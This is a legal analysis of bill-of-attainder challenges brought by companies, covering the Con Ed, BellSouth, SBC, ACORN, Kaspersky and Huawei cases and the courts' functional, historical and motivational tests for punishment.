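An agreement with the state's Public Service Commission let Con Ed do this if it had incurred the costs prudently. Otherwise, the commission could block the increase and order refunds. The legislature was already at work when the commission opened a review in March 2000. According to the trial court's ruling, *Consolidated Edison Co. of New York, Inc. v. Pataki* (N.D.N.Y. 2000), legislators drafted their own bill after the commission declined to suspend the increase immediately. They introduced it on March 20 and passed it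 a week later without amendment.

The statute began by declaring that Con Ed, by running generators it knew to be defective, had "failed to exercise reasonable care" for its customers' health, safety and economic interests. It then ordered the commission to bar the company from charging customers for any of the replacement power and to make the company refund what they had already paid. The commission estimated the cost to Con Ed at about $250 million. Governor George Pataki signed the bill on August 8, and Con Ed sued six days later.

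The trial judge held that the statute was a bill of attainder and violated equal protection. The Second Circuit doubted the equal protection ruling but agreed that the statute was an attainder. Walker called a retrospective focus "indispensable" to a bill of attainder, meaning that the law defines past conduct as wrongdoing and then punishes it. New York's statute dealt with one company's conduct in one past incident. The legislature had also bypassed a commission whose job was to decide whether Con Ed had been imprudent. Walker said that legislators have much more freedom to change future rates, even for a single utility.

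The finding of guilt did not by itself make the law a punishment. Under the historical test, Walker thought it was a close question whether preventing a company from recovering its costs was the same as confiscating its property, and he did not decide it. He used the functional test to decide whether the law was a punishment, asking what each part of the $250 million was for.

Walker accepted that the legislature could have good reasons for making Con Ed pay for its own mistake. Customers had done nothing wrong, and making a negligent company pay damages is not ordinarily punishment. Bearing such costs might also encourage a monopoly to be more careful, since it has no competitors to keep it efficient. The state could not rely on public safety, because Congress has reserved the regulation of nuclear safety to the federal government. If the statute had covered only the costs of negligence,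 Walker would have upheld it.

But Con Ed would have had to close the plant to replace the generators even if it had done everything properly. It would then have bought power from others and charged its customers for it, and the state would not have objected. The statute made Con Ed absorb these ordinary costs along with the extra ones, such as overtime and damage to other equipment. Making Con Ed absorb the ordinary costs did not compensate customers for a loss, because they would have paid them anyway. Nor did it give utilities a reason to act sooner, because a prompt replacement would have cost about as much. Walker could see no purpose left except punishment. The legislature could easily have limited the ban to the extra costs, but instead it had "piled on" a burden out of proportion to the harm.

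The debates supported this conclusion. One of the bill's sponsors, Senator Guy Velella, said Con Ed had done "a terrible thing" and that his law would "stop them and punish them." Another senator said the company should be penalized. Walker said these remarks alone would not have been nearly enough. Since the statute had only one operative provision, he struck down all of it, although the trial court never calculated how much of the $250 million was excessive.

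Walker's reasoning about costs is more convincing than his claim that every attainder must look backward. As Warren noted in *Brown*, Parliament often used attainders as precautions. Smith, in his Fifth Circuit dissent, imagined a statute that sentences a man to death because he has announced criminal tendencies, though he has not yet committed a crime. That statute would plainly be an attainder, even though it punishes no past offense. Retrospective focus is better understood as strong evidence of punishment than as a requirement. When a legislature assigns the costs of a single finished event to one company, it does what a judge does in a lawsuit, and it is harder to believe it was making policy.

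### The Bell telephone companies

Companies that challenged acts of Congress in the 1990s had less success. In 1974 the Justice Department sued AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, for using its local monopolies to dominate long-distance service and equipment. AT&T settled in 1982 by agreeing to give up its 22 local telephone companies, known as the Bell operating companies. Because the Bell companies kept their local monopolies, the settlement barred them from long-distance service, telephone equipment and information services. A court lifted the bar on information services in 1991.

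Congress replaced the settlement with the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Most of its rules applied to all local telephone companies, but several "special provisions" applied only to the 20 remaining Bell companies, which Congress listed by name. These were line-of-business restrictions, which bar a company from one kind of business but leave it free to pursue others. The Bell companies compared them to the laws that had barred Cummings from preaching and Brown from union office. On December 31, 1997, a federal judge in Texas agreed and struck the provisions down as a bill of attainder.

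The judge's decision did not last. In May 1998, in a decision usually called *BellSouth I*, the D.C. Circuit rejected BellSouth's separate challenge to one of the provisions, which limited electronic publishing, such as news and databases, over a Bell company's own telephone lines. A Bell company could still publish through a separate affiliate or a joint venture that kept its own books, staff and property, and the limit expired in February 2000. BellSouth's lawyer conceded that his client could simply set up a wholly owned subsidiary.

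Judge Stephen Williams, writing for the majority, thought any resemblance to a ban on a profession was "very loose indeed." He compared the provision to the Glass-Steagall Act, which kept commercial banks out of investment banking and which nobody had considered a bill of attainder. Congress also had an ordinary economic reason for the provision. A company that controls the only telephone line into a house can give its own services better access to the line than its rivals get, and can hide the costs of a new business in its regulated telephone charges.

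BellSouth asked why, if that was the worry, Congress had left out GTE, another large local telephone company, which had 18.4 million lines to BellSouth's 24.5 million. Williams answered that GTE's lines were scattered over 27 states, while BellSouth's were concentrated in nine. A Bell company was therefore more likely to control both ends of a call, and regulators would find it harder to compare its costs with those of a dominant neighbor. This is a plausible reason for treating the companies differently, which was enough to satisfy the functional test.

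Judge David Sentelle dissented, noting that Congress had named 20 of more than 1,300 local telephone companies. If Congress was worried about monopoly power, he argued, it could have described the kind of company that has it and let courts decide which ones fit. Naming the companies suggested to him that Congress was punishing them for their past. He also rejected the majority's reliance on the ways the law let companies avoid the ban, because a light punishment is still a punishment. That is logically correct, but judges have to infer whether a law is punitive, and a legislature that wanted to punish BellSouth would probably not have let a subsidiary do what the company could not.

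The D.C. Circuit's second *BellSouth Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (1998), or *BellSouth II*, concerned a tougher rule with no expiry date. A Bell company could not offer long-distance service from its own region until it had opened its local network to competitors, met a 14-item checklist and satisfied the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Judge Harry Edwards upheld the rule because the company could free itself by meeting these conditions. He compared it to the student aid law, which only required a student to register for the draft, and to pollution rules that let a chemical company operate once it installs the right equipment. He wrote that the laws the Supreme Court had struck down were different because they branded people as disloyal.

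BellSouth's lawyer in both cases was Laurence Tribe, who wrote a leading treatise on constitutional law, and Edwards quoted the treatise against him. Tribe had written that a government bailout for Chrysler might burden Ford, but that nobody would call it an attainder.

The restrictions were harder to escape in practice than these comparisons imply. Unlike a student, who could register for the draft by himself, a Bell company needed a rival to enter its market and the FCC to approve its application. When SBC, another of the regional telephone companies, applied to offer long-distance service in Oklahoma, it pointed to a competitor with 20 local customers. The competitor was not charging those customers, and the FCC rejected the application. The FCC also rejected BellSouth's application for South Carolina.

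SBC had won in Texas, but in September 1998 the Fifth Circuit reversed that judgment by two votes to one. Judge Grady Jolly admitted that the FCC's conditions were stiff but thought the companies could meet them when it suited their business. He relied on their ability to escape the restrictions this way, on Congress's aim of promoting competition, and on the lack of clear evidence that Congress wanted to punish anyone. He added that the special provisions were part of a bargain. The 1996 Act freed the Bell companies from the old settlement and immediately let them sell long-distance service outside their own regions. SBC's chairman had publicly called the Act "landmark legislation" and said the company was happy with the "pathways" it offered.

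In his dissent, Smith accused the majority of inventing an exception for punishments with a preventive aim. He read *Nixon* to mean that a law barring a named party from an occupation is void whatever its purpose. But the Court in *Nixon* called such a law only "suspect," and judges may uphold a suspect law after a closer look. Smith was more persuasive when he argued that the bargain could not save the law. Because the clause limits Congress's power, he wrote, a company cannot consent to an attainder, just as it cannot give a court jurisdiction by consent. Still, SBC's enthusiasm is useful evidence that the law was not a punishment, since companies do not usually welcome being punished.

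### ACORN

The Second Circuit returned to the subject in *ACORN v. United States* (2010). ACORN was a nonprofit corporation that organized people in poor neighborhoods, registered voters and gave advice on housing and taxes. In September 2009 activists released hidden-camera videos that appeared to show some of its employees advising on how to conceal a prostitution business. Congress quickly barred federal money for ACORN and its affiliates in a spending law, and repeated the ban in later ones. A federal judge in Brooklyn held that the ban was a bill of attainder.

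The appeals court disagreed. Federal grants made up only about a tenth of ACORN's income, and Congress had not stopped the group from doing its work with money from other sources. The judges thought withholding grants for a limited time was much milder than the permanent ban on government employment in *Lovett*. They also accepted that Congress wanted to protect public funds from mismanagement, and did not think hostile speeches by individual members proved otherwise.

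Con Ed's victory is hard to explain by the law's focus on past conduct alone, because ACORN lost even though Congress was reacting to its past misconduct. Congress was also reacting to past misconduct, to some extent, in the telephone cases, but the Bell restrictions would have made sense even if AT&T had never broken a law, because the danger came from owning the local lines. The ban on ACORN's grants did depend on blame, but it concerned money Congress had not yet given, and a government may reasonably stop funding a group it no longer trusts. New York charged Con Ed for something that had already happened. The company could not avoid the charge by changing its behavior, and a substantial part of the money had no connection to the harm its negligence had caused.

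Con Ed was also challenging a state law. Walker did not rely on *Brown*'s separation-of-powers argument, because the US Constitution does not govern how states divide power among their branches. A company challenging an act of Congress can also use that argument, but BellSouth, SBC and ACORN all used it, or could have, and lost.

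## Why did Kaspersky lose?

Kaspersky lost because the judges believed that Congress had banned its products from federal computers to protect those computers. In November 2018 the D.C. Circuit held that the ban was a reasonable response to a security risk and therefore not a punishment. The opinion applies the functional test step by step, which shows how the test works and where it is weak.

### From the hearings to the ban

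Eugene Kaspersky and a few associates founded the company in 1997. It is based in Moscow, but about 80 percent of its sales came from outside Russia, according to Kaspersky Lab's *Complaint* (2018). Its main product is antivirus software, which needs access to almost every file on a computer to look for threats. Software with that access can also copy files to its maker's servers, ignore a malicious program or install one disguised as an update. Customers therefore have to trust whoever controls the software.

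American officials lost that trust in 2017, after Russia interfered in the 2016 presidential election. In March, Senator Marco Rubio asked a panel of cybersecurity experts whether they would use Kaspersky's products, and their answers differed. In May, six heads of intelligence agencies told senators they would not. In July, Eugene Kaspersky wrote to the Secretary of Homeland Security, offering information and denying any improper ties to the Russian government. The department replied in August that it would be in touch. According to Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly's 2018 opinion in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States of America*, the company next heard from the department on September 13, when the department ordered agencies to remove the software.

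The order, Binding Operational Directive 17-01, gave agencies 30 days to find Kaspersky products on their systems, 60 days to plan their removal and 90 days to start removing them. It exempted national security systems. Acting Secretary Elaine Duke based it on the software's deep access, on the flow of users' data to servers in Russia or accessible from there, on the company's ties to Russian intelligence, and on laws that let Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB), an intelligence agency, demand help from Russian companies. She wrote that the risk existed whether or not anyone had already misused the products, and she did not accuse Kaspersky of wrongdoing. Kaspersky sent a long rebuttal in November and met officials, but Duke confirmed the directive on December 6.

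Meanwhile, Congress was writing its own ban into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense statute. Senator Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire first proposed to stop the Defense Department from using Kaspersky software, then widened her amendment to cover the whole government and the company's hardware and services. The House passed the final bill on November 14. That day, Jeanette Manfra, a senior Homeland Security official, testified that the government had no conclusive evidence that Kaspersky had facilitated a breach of federal systems. The Senate passed the bill two days later, and President Donald Trump signed it in December.

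Section 1634 of the Act barred the entire federal government from using Kaspersky's hardware, software or services from October 1, 2018. The ban also covered the company's successors, its affiliates and any product it had helped develop. It had no expiry date, and Congress gave Kaspersky no procedure for getting it lifted. In a separate subsection, Congress told the Secretary of Defense to review how the government removes suspect products in general.

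### Two lawsuits

Kaspersky sued the Department of Homeland Security on December 18, 2017, arguing that the directive violated due process and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions. The government answered that winning would do the company no good, because section 1634 would keep its products out anyway. On February 12, 2018, Kaspersky filed a second suit challenging section 1634 as a bill of attainder. Federal News Network reported at the time that legal experts thought this suit put the company in a strong legal position.

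Kollar-Kotelly dismissed both suits on May 30. Three appeals judges heard argument in September and unanimously affirmed her rulings on November 30, in an opinion by Judge David Tatel. The government conceded that the ban singled out Kaspersky, since Congress had named the company, so the attainder claim depended only on whether the ban was a punishment.

### How the functional test works

Tatel began with the functional test, which the D.C. Circuit considers the most important of the three. Under this test, a judge identifies the law's nonpunitive purpose and weighs it against the burden on the target. A severe imbalance suggests that the stated purpose is a pretense, though the Constitution does not require the two to balance. If Congress charged a company a billion dollars to recover a $100 debt, a judge would reasonably doubt that recovering the debt was its only purpose.

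Judges look for two kinds of mismatch between a law's purpose and the burdens it imposes. A law is overbroad if it burdens the target much more than its purpose requires, which judges check by considering less burdensome alternatives. Tatel listed several features that lighten a burden: procedures that protect the target's legal rights, an expiry date, a chance to end the burden by taking corrective action, and conditions instead of an absolute ban. Section 1634 had none of these for Kaspersky. A law is underinclusive if it burdens one party and spares others who present the same problem. In *Foretich*, for example, Congress claimed to be protecting children, but the law helped only one child.

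The harder issue is how much mismatch between a statute and its purpose a court should tolerate. Under rational basis review, the most lenient standard in constitutional law, a judge upholds a statute if it could serve some legitimate purpose, even one Congress never had in mind. Under narrow tailoring, the statute must fit its purpose closely. The functional test lies between the two. It requires the nonpunitive purpose to be the real one, but Congress may choose among reasonable ways of pursuing it and may read the evidence differently from a judge.

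The D.C. Circuit had described this middle standard in two ways. In some passages it asked for a "rational connection" or a "coherent and reasonable nexus" between burden and purpose. In others it required the nonpunitive aims to be "sufficiently clear and convincing," which sounds more demanding. Tatel admitted that the cases were "less than pellucid" and declined to choose, because he thought section 1634 easily met the stricter version. The choice could decide a case in which Congress had a believable reason for a severe law but little evidence for it.

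### Weighing the ban

The statute's purpose was easy to identify as protecting federal computers from attack, which Kaspersky agreed is, in general, a legitimate aim. The Director of National Intelligence had told senators that Russia had an advanced and increasingly aggressive cyber program. Other witnesses had warned Congress that the Russian government could get into federal computers through Kaspersky's software even without the company's cooperation.

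The two sides disagreed far more about the burden. Kollar-Kotelly noted that federal agencies' active licenses in September 2017 were worth less than $54,000 to the company, about 0.03 percent of its annual U.S. sales. Kaspersky replied that this figure missed most of the damage, because other customers would avoid an antivirus program that Congress had called dangerous. Kaspersky Lab's *Appellants' Reply in Support of Emergency Motion to Stay* (2018) put the harm in the "millions of dollars." The company's lawyers later compared the ban to a law forbidding the government to use planes made by "Wright Bros., Inc." on security grounds. They argued that airlines would buy fewer of the planes and passengers would avoid the airlines that flew them.

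The analogy is persuasive, and Tatel accepted that the ban might impose "serious financial and reputational costs." But everyone except the government remained free to buy the software. He weighed those costs against the "not insignificant" chance that Kaspersky's products would compromise federal systems and the great harm that could follow. Congress did not have to wait for an attack before acting. Judge Harry Edwards had been blunter at oral argument, according to Nextgov's *Kaspersky Faces Tough Questions at Appeals Court* (2018). Given the concern about Russian intrusion, he told the company's lawyer, "I don't see an imbalance."

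Tatel concluded that section 1634 was "prophylactic, not punitive." Taken by itself, that contrast conflicts with *Brown*, where the Supreme Court said that a preventive measure can still be a punishment. Kaspersky's lawyers made this point in their *Reply Brief of Appellants* (Fayhee, Christensen and Halpin, 2018). They objected that the government was relying on a 1950 decision whose reasoning *Brown* had rejected. That decision had treated the difference between preventing future acts and punishing past ones as decisive. Tatel did not cite the 1950 case or discuss this part of *Brown*.

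The judge could have reached the same result, with better support, by weighing the law's burden against its aim instead of relying on the label "prophylactic." Locking a man up to prevent crimes is punishment, whatever the reason for it, because it takes away nearly all his freedom. Removing a program from the government's own computers takes much less from its maker, and the government cannot achieve its security aim without doing so.

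### The alternatives Kaspersky proposed

Kaspersky argued that Congress could have protected federal computers with less harm to the company. Tatel thought that each alternative Kaspersky proposed would either have protected the computers less well or barely have helped the company, so Congress's failure to adopt them did not suggest that it wanted to punish Kaspersky.

Kaspersky's main proposal was debarment, the ordinary procedure agencies use to exclude contractors they do not trust. The company preferred it for its procedural safeguards. Tatel replied that debarment applies only to future contracts. Agencies could have kept the Kaspersky software they already had, and contractors could still have used some of its products in government work. Kaspersky also could not explain how the safeguards would have saved its federal sales. Tatel called debarment "the worst of all worlds" because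 the company would have lost the business and federal computers would have stayed at risk.

Debarment alone would not have been enough, but the directive was already making most agencies remove the software they had. Together, the two would have achieved much of what Congress wanted, but they would have left gaps because the directive exempted national security systems and covered only "Kaspersky-branded" security products. Kaspersky also could not easily recommend this combination, because it was asking the same judges to revive its suit against the directive.

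Kaspersky also proposed an expiry date for the ban. Tatel rejected it because the protection would lapse, but he did not consider that Congress could renew the ban if the danger continued. Still, the missing expiry date is poor evidence of punishment, because Congress had no reason to expect Russia to lose interest in American computers by a particular year.

Another proposal was to let agencies use the products if the company stopped operating in Russia. Tatel thought this would merely replace one burden with another. That answer is odd, because a company that can choose between leaving Russia and losing its federal sales is no worse off than one that must lose them. A better answer would have been that the condition might not work, since closing the Moscow headquarters would not have ended Eugene Kaspersky's personal ties to Russian officials, which also worried Congress.

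Finally, the company suggested banning its hardware and software but not its services. Tatel did not say whether this proposal would have protected the computers too little or helped Kaspersky too little. Kollar-Kotelly, who considered a similar proposal to ban only the software, thought Congress could reasonably have decided that it needed a broad ban. Her reasoning is convincing for any service that gives the company access to an agency's network, but less so for work such as a written report about a group of hackers. A court that wanted the closest possible fit might have exempted such work, but the functional test does not require so close a fit.

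### A class of its own

Kaspersky's strongest argument was that the ban was underinclusive. Its lawyers said Congress could have barred the products of any cybersecurity company that gives information to the FSB, does business in Russia, keeps servers there or uses Russian networks. Each company could then have chosen between its ties to Russia and federal contracts. Most of the government's reasons applied to such companies generally, yet Congress had banned only Kaspersky. The lawyers compared this mismatch to the one in *Foretich*.

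Tatel answered that Kaspersky had not identified another product as open to misuse as its own. Congress could reasonably have found that Kaspersky's ties to Russia differed "in degree and kind" from those of the many other companies that operate there. Of these companies, the experts had warned only about Kaspersky. He concluded that it was in a class of its own, like President Nixon, whose papers had been the only ones in immediate danger.

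He had pressed the comparison at oral argument. Kaspersky was the only multinational computer security company based in Russia, so he doubted that Congress could write a meaningful general category that covered Kaspersky and other companies. According to Nextgov, he joked that Congress could have passed a law about all disgraced former presidents who possessed Oval Office tapes, but that nobody would have been fooled.

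But Kaspersky's proposed category was companies that do business in Russia, not companies based there, so it would have included some of Kaspersky's Western rivals. Fayhee and colleagues cited Reuters reports that SAP, Symantec and McAfee had let Russian authorities search for weaknesses in software that the American government used widely. They suggested that Congress had found it politically easier to name one company than to offend many well-known ones. Symantec and McAfee also made antivirus software, so the type of product does not explain why Congress left them out.

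The location of Kaspersky's leadership better explains why it lost. The Russian government can put more pressure on a company whose founder and headquarters are in Moscow than on one that can refuse a demand and leave. Judge Tatel did not develop this point, but it gives Congress a reason unrelated to blame for treating Kaspersky differently. In *Foretich*, Congress had no comparable reason to protect one child and ignore others in the same position.

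Tatel also relied on the general review Congress ordered in the same section. He compared it to the commission Congress set up when it took Nixon's papers, and called section 1634 "triage, not punishment." Ordering a review takes a legislature little effort, so the review alone is weak evidence of Congress's motives. But Nextgov's *Kaspersky Appeal Hurtles Toward Courtroom Arguments* (2018) reported that in August 2018 the President signed a defense bill barring contracts involving the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. That makes it more plausible that Congress was addressing several risks and not simply acting out of hostility to Kaspersky.

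### Disgrace and the departing customer

Under the historical test, Kaspersky admitted that the ban did not exactly match any traditional punishment. But it argued that the ban resembled old exclusions from professions and that Congress had marked the company with what *Foretich* called a "brand of infamy or disloyalty."

Neither court thought that Congress had excluded Kaspersky from its profession. The company could still sell antivirus software around the world, including to American businesses and households. Its lawyers tried to define its profession as federal contracting, but Kollar-Kotelly replied, "That is not a vocation." They also suggested in a footnote that the ban was a confiscation because it would lower the company's sale price. She rejected this too. Kaspersky had no property right in contracts that the government might never have given it, and a possible fall in its sale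 price was too remote to count as a taking of its property.

Kaspersky cited a few trial court decisions in favor of organizations. One judge had compared a Florida law that barred a youth nonprofit from state contracts to the laws that led the framers to ban attainders. Another had viewed a North Carolina law that cut Planned Parenthood off from state grants and contracts similarly. Kollar-Kotelly distinguished both cases because the Florida law would have put the nonprofit out of its existing business and the North Carolina law would have forced Planned Parenthood to close facilities and lay off employees. She did not rule out that losing revenue could damage a company so badly that it amounts to an employment ban. A company that depended on federal contracts would therefore have a better claim than Kaspersky did.

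Tatel answered the argument about infamy by distinguishing companies from people. A person has neighbors, friends and usually only one country, and public disgrace hurts him and his family. For a company, reputation is an asset it builds and sells. Losing it "exacts no psychological cost," which is why a company that wins a libel case can recover only its lost profits. Tatel added that, apart from Foretich, the people in the famous cases had suffered for their political beliefs.

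Companies don't feel shame, which is a good reason not to equate Kaspersky's embarrassment with Foretich's. But a legislature can still punish a company, and Con Ed won its case over its $250 million. If reputation is an asset, deliberately destroying it could be a way of fining the company. Tatel did not rule this out. He said that Congress might be able to brand a corporation so severely that the branding became a punishment, but he did not say what that would take.

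In his view, section 1634 was "no more than a customer's decision to take its business elsewhere." Kaspersky could argue that the government was not an ordinary customer, because a contracting rule published in June 2018 also barred contractors from using Kaspersky products to produce their work for the government. But a cautious private customer might make the same demand, and the contractors could still use the software for other work.

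*Lovett* is a more serious difficulty for the comparison because the Supreme Court rejected the argument that Congress was merely deciding how to spend public money. Congress had also appealed to security. Fayhee and colleagues quoted a House report saying that nobody who supported subversive organizations should hold a government "position of trust." So a law can be a bill of attainder even if it concerns only whom the government pays and Congress sincerely believes that the target is dangerous.

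Congress excluded Lovett and the two other men because of their opinions, whereas it excluded Kaspersky's products because of what the software could do and who might gain control of it. The department responsible for federal cybersecurity agreed with Congress about the software. The customer comparison is sound when the customer objects to the product, but it would not protect a law that cancelled a company's contracts because of its owner's politics.

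### What Senator Shaheen said

For the motivational test, Kaspersky relied on Shaheen's statements. In a *New York Times* article on September 4, 2017, she wrote that the company had "extensive ties to Russian intelligence" and that its software was an "alarming national security vulnerability." She said she feared that a huge breach of security data had already occurred. Two weeks later, when the Senate passed its version of the bill, she said that "the case against Kaspersky Lab is overwhelming." The company's lawyers argued that Congress had acted in haste, without a floor debate on the ban or any findings of its own.

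Shaheen's announcement sounds a little prosecutorial, but in the next few sentences she spoke of removing a vulnerability. Tatel found no wish to punish in her statements. He added that even if she had wanted to punish Kaspersky, the company had no evidence that other members agreed with her, and a few remarks by one senator are not the "unmistakable evidence" that the test requires. Con Ed had far more evidence that New York's legislators intended to punish it.

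Kollar-Kotelly found more revealing evidence of Congress's purpose in the law itself, which prohibited agencies from using Kaspersky products and so made them search their systems and remove the software at their own expense. If Congress had only wanted to hurt the company, it could have barred future purchases, which would have been cheaper, or charged Kaspersky for the removal. She also thought that silence in the legislative record would not have helped Kaspersky, because the challenger has to prove that Congress meant to punish.

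Tatel said he could not rule out that strong evidence under the historical or motivational test might save a claim that failed the functional test, but he thought Kaspersky's was "not even close" to such a case.

### What Congress had heard

Kaspersky lost on a motion to dismiss. At that stage, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would support a valid claim. The company therefore never reached discovery, when it could have demanded documents and questioned witnesses about why Congress had acted.

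Kaspersky's lawyers objected that Kollar-Kotelly, who had handled the two suits together, went beyond the complaint in the second suit by using hearing testimony and the Homeland Security file from the first as proof of facts. Tatel could not rule out that she had mixed the evidence from the two suits, but he thought it made no difference. An appeals court reviews a dismissal afresh, and he could uphold this one using only the complaint and the public record of Congress's work.

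Judge Tatel considered the congressional hearings under judicial notice, a rule that lets a judge accept a fact without evidence if nobody can reasonably dispute it. Kaspersky disputed the witnesses' claims about the company but accepted that they had made them. Tatel therefore used the hearings only to show what information Congress had when it passed the ban. If experts had told Congress that the software was dangerous, Congress could have passed the ban to remove what it believed was a danger, even if the experts were wrong.

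Tatel said he was not accepting the testimony as true. That approach works well for identifying Congress's purpose, but less well for weighing the purpose against the burden, because the judge then needs some idea of how great the danger was. Tatel was estimating the danger when he wrote of a "not insignificant probability" that the software could have compromised federal systems, and his only source for the estimate was that testimony. He could have avoided the problem by asking only whether Congress could reasonably have believed the danger was serious. That would be easier to justify at such an early stage, but it would move the functional test closer to rational basis review.

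Some of the testimony favored Kaspersky. Fayhee and colleagues quoted Thomas Rid, a professor of security studies, who told senators that he would use Kaspersky's products together with a competitor's and that, on the public evidence, the company was "not an arm of the Russian government." The lawyers warned that if a few hostile answers at a hearing were enough for a dismissal, the government could easily defeat any challenge to an act of Congress.

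The warning is exaggerated, since New York's legislators also had plenty of information about Con Ed, and the state still lost because part of the charge served no purpose but punishment. But the warning is partly right when Congress can give a security reason. If members hold hearings and speak carefully, a judge may dismiss the case before the challenger can find out whether they had another motive.

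### The suit against the directive

The first suit failed for lack of standing. A plaintiff in federal court must show that a ruling in its favor would probably remedy its injury. The court had upheld section 1634, which banned everything the directive banned and more, so cancelling the directive would have changed nothing for Kaspersky.

Kaspersky argued that cancelling the directive would at least restore its right to sell to the government until the statutory ban took effect in October 2018. Kollar-Kotelly called this right worthless, because no agency would buy and install software that it would have to remove within months. Kaspersky also said that customers had named the directive as their reason for returning its products. Kaspersky Lab's *Reply Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Application for Preliminary Injunction* (2018) cited *Foretich*, where the court had let a father challenge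 a law that damaged his reputation even though other events had damaged it too. Kollar-Kotelly replied that only one official judgment had harmed the father in *Foretich*. Several branches of the government had called Kaspersky's software a risk, so striking out one of those statements would leave the others.

The ruling on the directive follows from the decision on section 1634, but it meant that no court decided whether the evidence justified the directive, or whether the department should have heard Kaspersky before issuing it. For the directive, unlike the statute, an agency had compiled evidence and invited the company to respond. Congress made that evidence irrelevant by passing a broader ban. Kaspersky complained that the two political branches could escape review by each doing the same harm separately.

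## Why did Huawei lose, although its ban reached further?

Huawei lost because Amos Mazzant, a federal judge in Texas, thought Congress was refusing to buy products it considered dangerous, as it had with Kaspersky. The Huawei ban also pressed private companies to stop using the equipment, but in *Huawei Technologies USA, Inc. et al v. United States of America* (2020), he found a security reason for that too. His conclusion is probably right, though some of his reasoning is weak.

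### What section 889 prohibits

Ren Zhengfei, a former engineer in the Chinese army, founded Huawei in 1987, and it became the world's largest maker of telecommunications equipment. In 2011 the company published an open letter denying that it threatened American security and inviting the US government to investigate (Mulligan and Linebaugh, *Huawei and U.S. Law*, 2021). The House intelligence committee spent almost a year investigating Huawei and ZTE, a smaller Chinese rival. Its October 2012 report made no explicit finding of wrongdoing, but concluded that the two companies "cannot be trusted to be free of foreign state influence."

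Congress began with narrow restrictions. From 2013 its spending laws limited what a few agencies could buy from companies with ties to the Chinese government. In December 2017 it barred the Defense Department from buying Huawei and ZTE equipment for its nuclear and homeland defense missions. Section 889 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2019, which became law on August 13, 2018, applied to the whole executive branch. It contains three prohibitions:

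- An agency may not buy a system that uses the covered equipment as a "substantial or essential component" or as critical technology.
- An agency may not contract with a company that uses such a system itself, even for work that has nothing to do with the government.
- An agency may not spend grant or loan money on such a system.

The ban on purchases took effect after one year and the other two bans after two years. Section 889 covers telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, except equipment that can neither route users' data nor let anyone see it. It also covers video and telecommunications equipment from Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua, but only when used for security purposes, such as guarding government buildings. The Secretary of Defense can add other companies that he reasonably believes the Chinese government owns, controls or is otherwise connected to, but he must first consult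 the Director of National Intelligence or the FBI director.

Congress had banned everything Kaspersky made, while section 889 does not cover all of Huawei's products. But contractors could still use Kaspersky's software for their private business. Under section 889, a telephone company that wants to serve a federal office generally cannot use Huawei routers in the core of its own network.

### The lawsuit

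Huawei and its American subsidiary, based in Plano, Texas, sued on March 6, 2019. Both sides later asked for summary judgment, in which a judge decides a case without a trial because nobody genuinely disputes the important facts. Kaspersky had complained that it lost before it could gather evidence, but Huawei asked for a decision on the documents. Judge Mazzant ruled for the government on February 18, 2020.

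Mazzant had asked for extra briefs on whether the clause protects corporations, and the government argued that it does not. He assumed that it does, because Huawei would lose either way. The government conceded that the statute singled out Huawei, so the attainder claim again depended on whether the statute punished the company. The House committee had explained the choice of Huawei and ZTE by describing them as the two largest Chinese-owned companies trying to sell critical network equipment in the United States, and Mazzant accepted them as a legitimate class of two.

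### Why the hearings were not a trial

Huawei argued in its complaint that Congress had judged the company "guilty" of a connection to the Chinese government. The wording of section 889 partly supports this argument. By naming Huawei and then letting the Secretary add companies "otherwise connected to" that government, Congress implied that Huawei already belonged in the category. A company added by the Secretary could ask a court to review that decision, but Huawei had no such decision to challenge. This resembles Warren's objection in *Brown*, that Congress may write a rule but must leave others to decide who fits it.

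Mazzant contrasted the case with *Lovett*, where a subcommittee had written its own definition of "subversive activity" and then found the three men guilty of it. Section 889 refers to no past incident and contains no accusation against Huawei. Congress had held hearings and drafted findings, but the Supreme Court has long recognized that legislators need information to write good laws. This is his best point, because if every investigation of a company counted as a trial, Congress could better protect its laws from challenge by investigating less.

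Mazzant also counted it in the government's favor that Congress had not put Huawei on trial or denied it a lawyer. That makes little sense, because a legislature that condemns a company without any hearing is at least as much at fault as one that holds an unfair hearing. The *Lovett* proceedings mattered because they showed that Congress was deciding whether particular men had done wrong. The House committee had made a judgment about Huawei too, but deciding not to trust a supplier is different from finding it guilty. A hospital that turns down a supplier it cannot check is not accusing that supplier of anything.

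Huawei separately argued that Congress had used powers belonging to the president and the courts when it applied a rule to one company. Mazzant rejected this as well, relying on *Plaut*, in which the Supreme Court had said that a law can deal with a particular case and still be legislation.

### Why Congress's silence was not fatal

Section 889 does not state its purpose, although earlier versions did. Two bills introduced in early 2018 each listed 12 findings about Chinese telecommunications companies, and the House added three more when it put a similar ban into the defense bill. Most were about risk, such as an FBI warning that China could use the equipment for spying. A few came closer to accusations. In one, Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said Huawei had given the Chinese state "intimate and extensive knowledge" of foreign telecommunications systems. Congress removed all the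 findings before passing the law.

Huawei argued that a law that singles out a company and gives no reason must be a punishment. It cited the remark in *Nixon* that judges may infer punishment where legitimate purposes "do not appear." Judge Mazzant replied that the purposes need not appear in the statute, and that he knew of no court that had required it. A judge can find them in reports and hearings. This is sensible, because if only the statute's text counted, Congress could protect any attainder by adding a preamble that states a legitimate purpose.

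Leaving out the findings may even have helped the government, because New York's written accusation against Con Ed had counted against the state's statute. Mazzant said that findings Congress had dropped could not represent its intent. This was a little one-sided, since he relied on the 2012 committee report, which Congress had never enacted either, as evidence of a protective purpose. But he added that even if the findings counted, they were about security risks. Overall, they would probably have helped the government more than Huawei.

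Judge Mazzant was too generous in letting the government define the law's purposes. Its lawyers said that Congress wanted to protect the networks of agencies, contractors and grant recipients from Chinese hacking and espionage, and to stop federal money from paying for risky products. Huawei complained that they had worked backward from the law's text to find these purposes. It thought the obvious purposes were national defense and the security of the government's own networks, and that section 889 served these poorly. Mazzant refused to test the law against the purposes Huawei proposed. This made the test almost impossible to fail on the government's second purpose, because a ban on spending federal money on Huawei equipment will always fit the aim of not spending federal money on it.

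Huawei also pointed out that agencies could keep the equipment they already had. Congress had made agencies remove Kaspersky's installed software, which helped the government in that case, but it could not make the same argument against Huawei. Mazzant answered that courts do not ask whether Congress could have done more. He also suggested that section 889 made the market more diverse, although removing two suppliers would normally make it less so.

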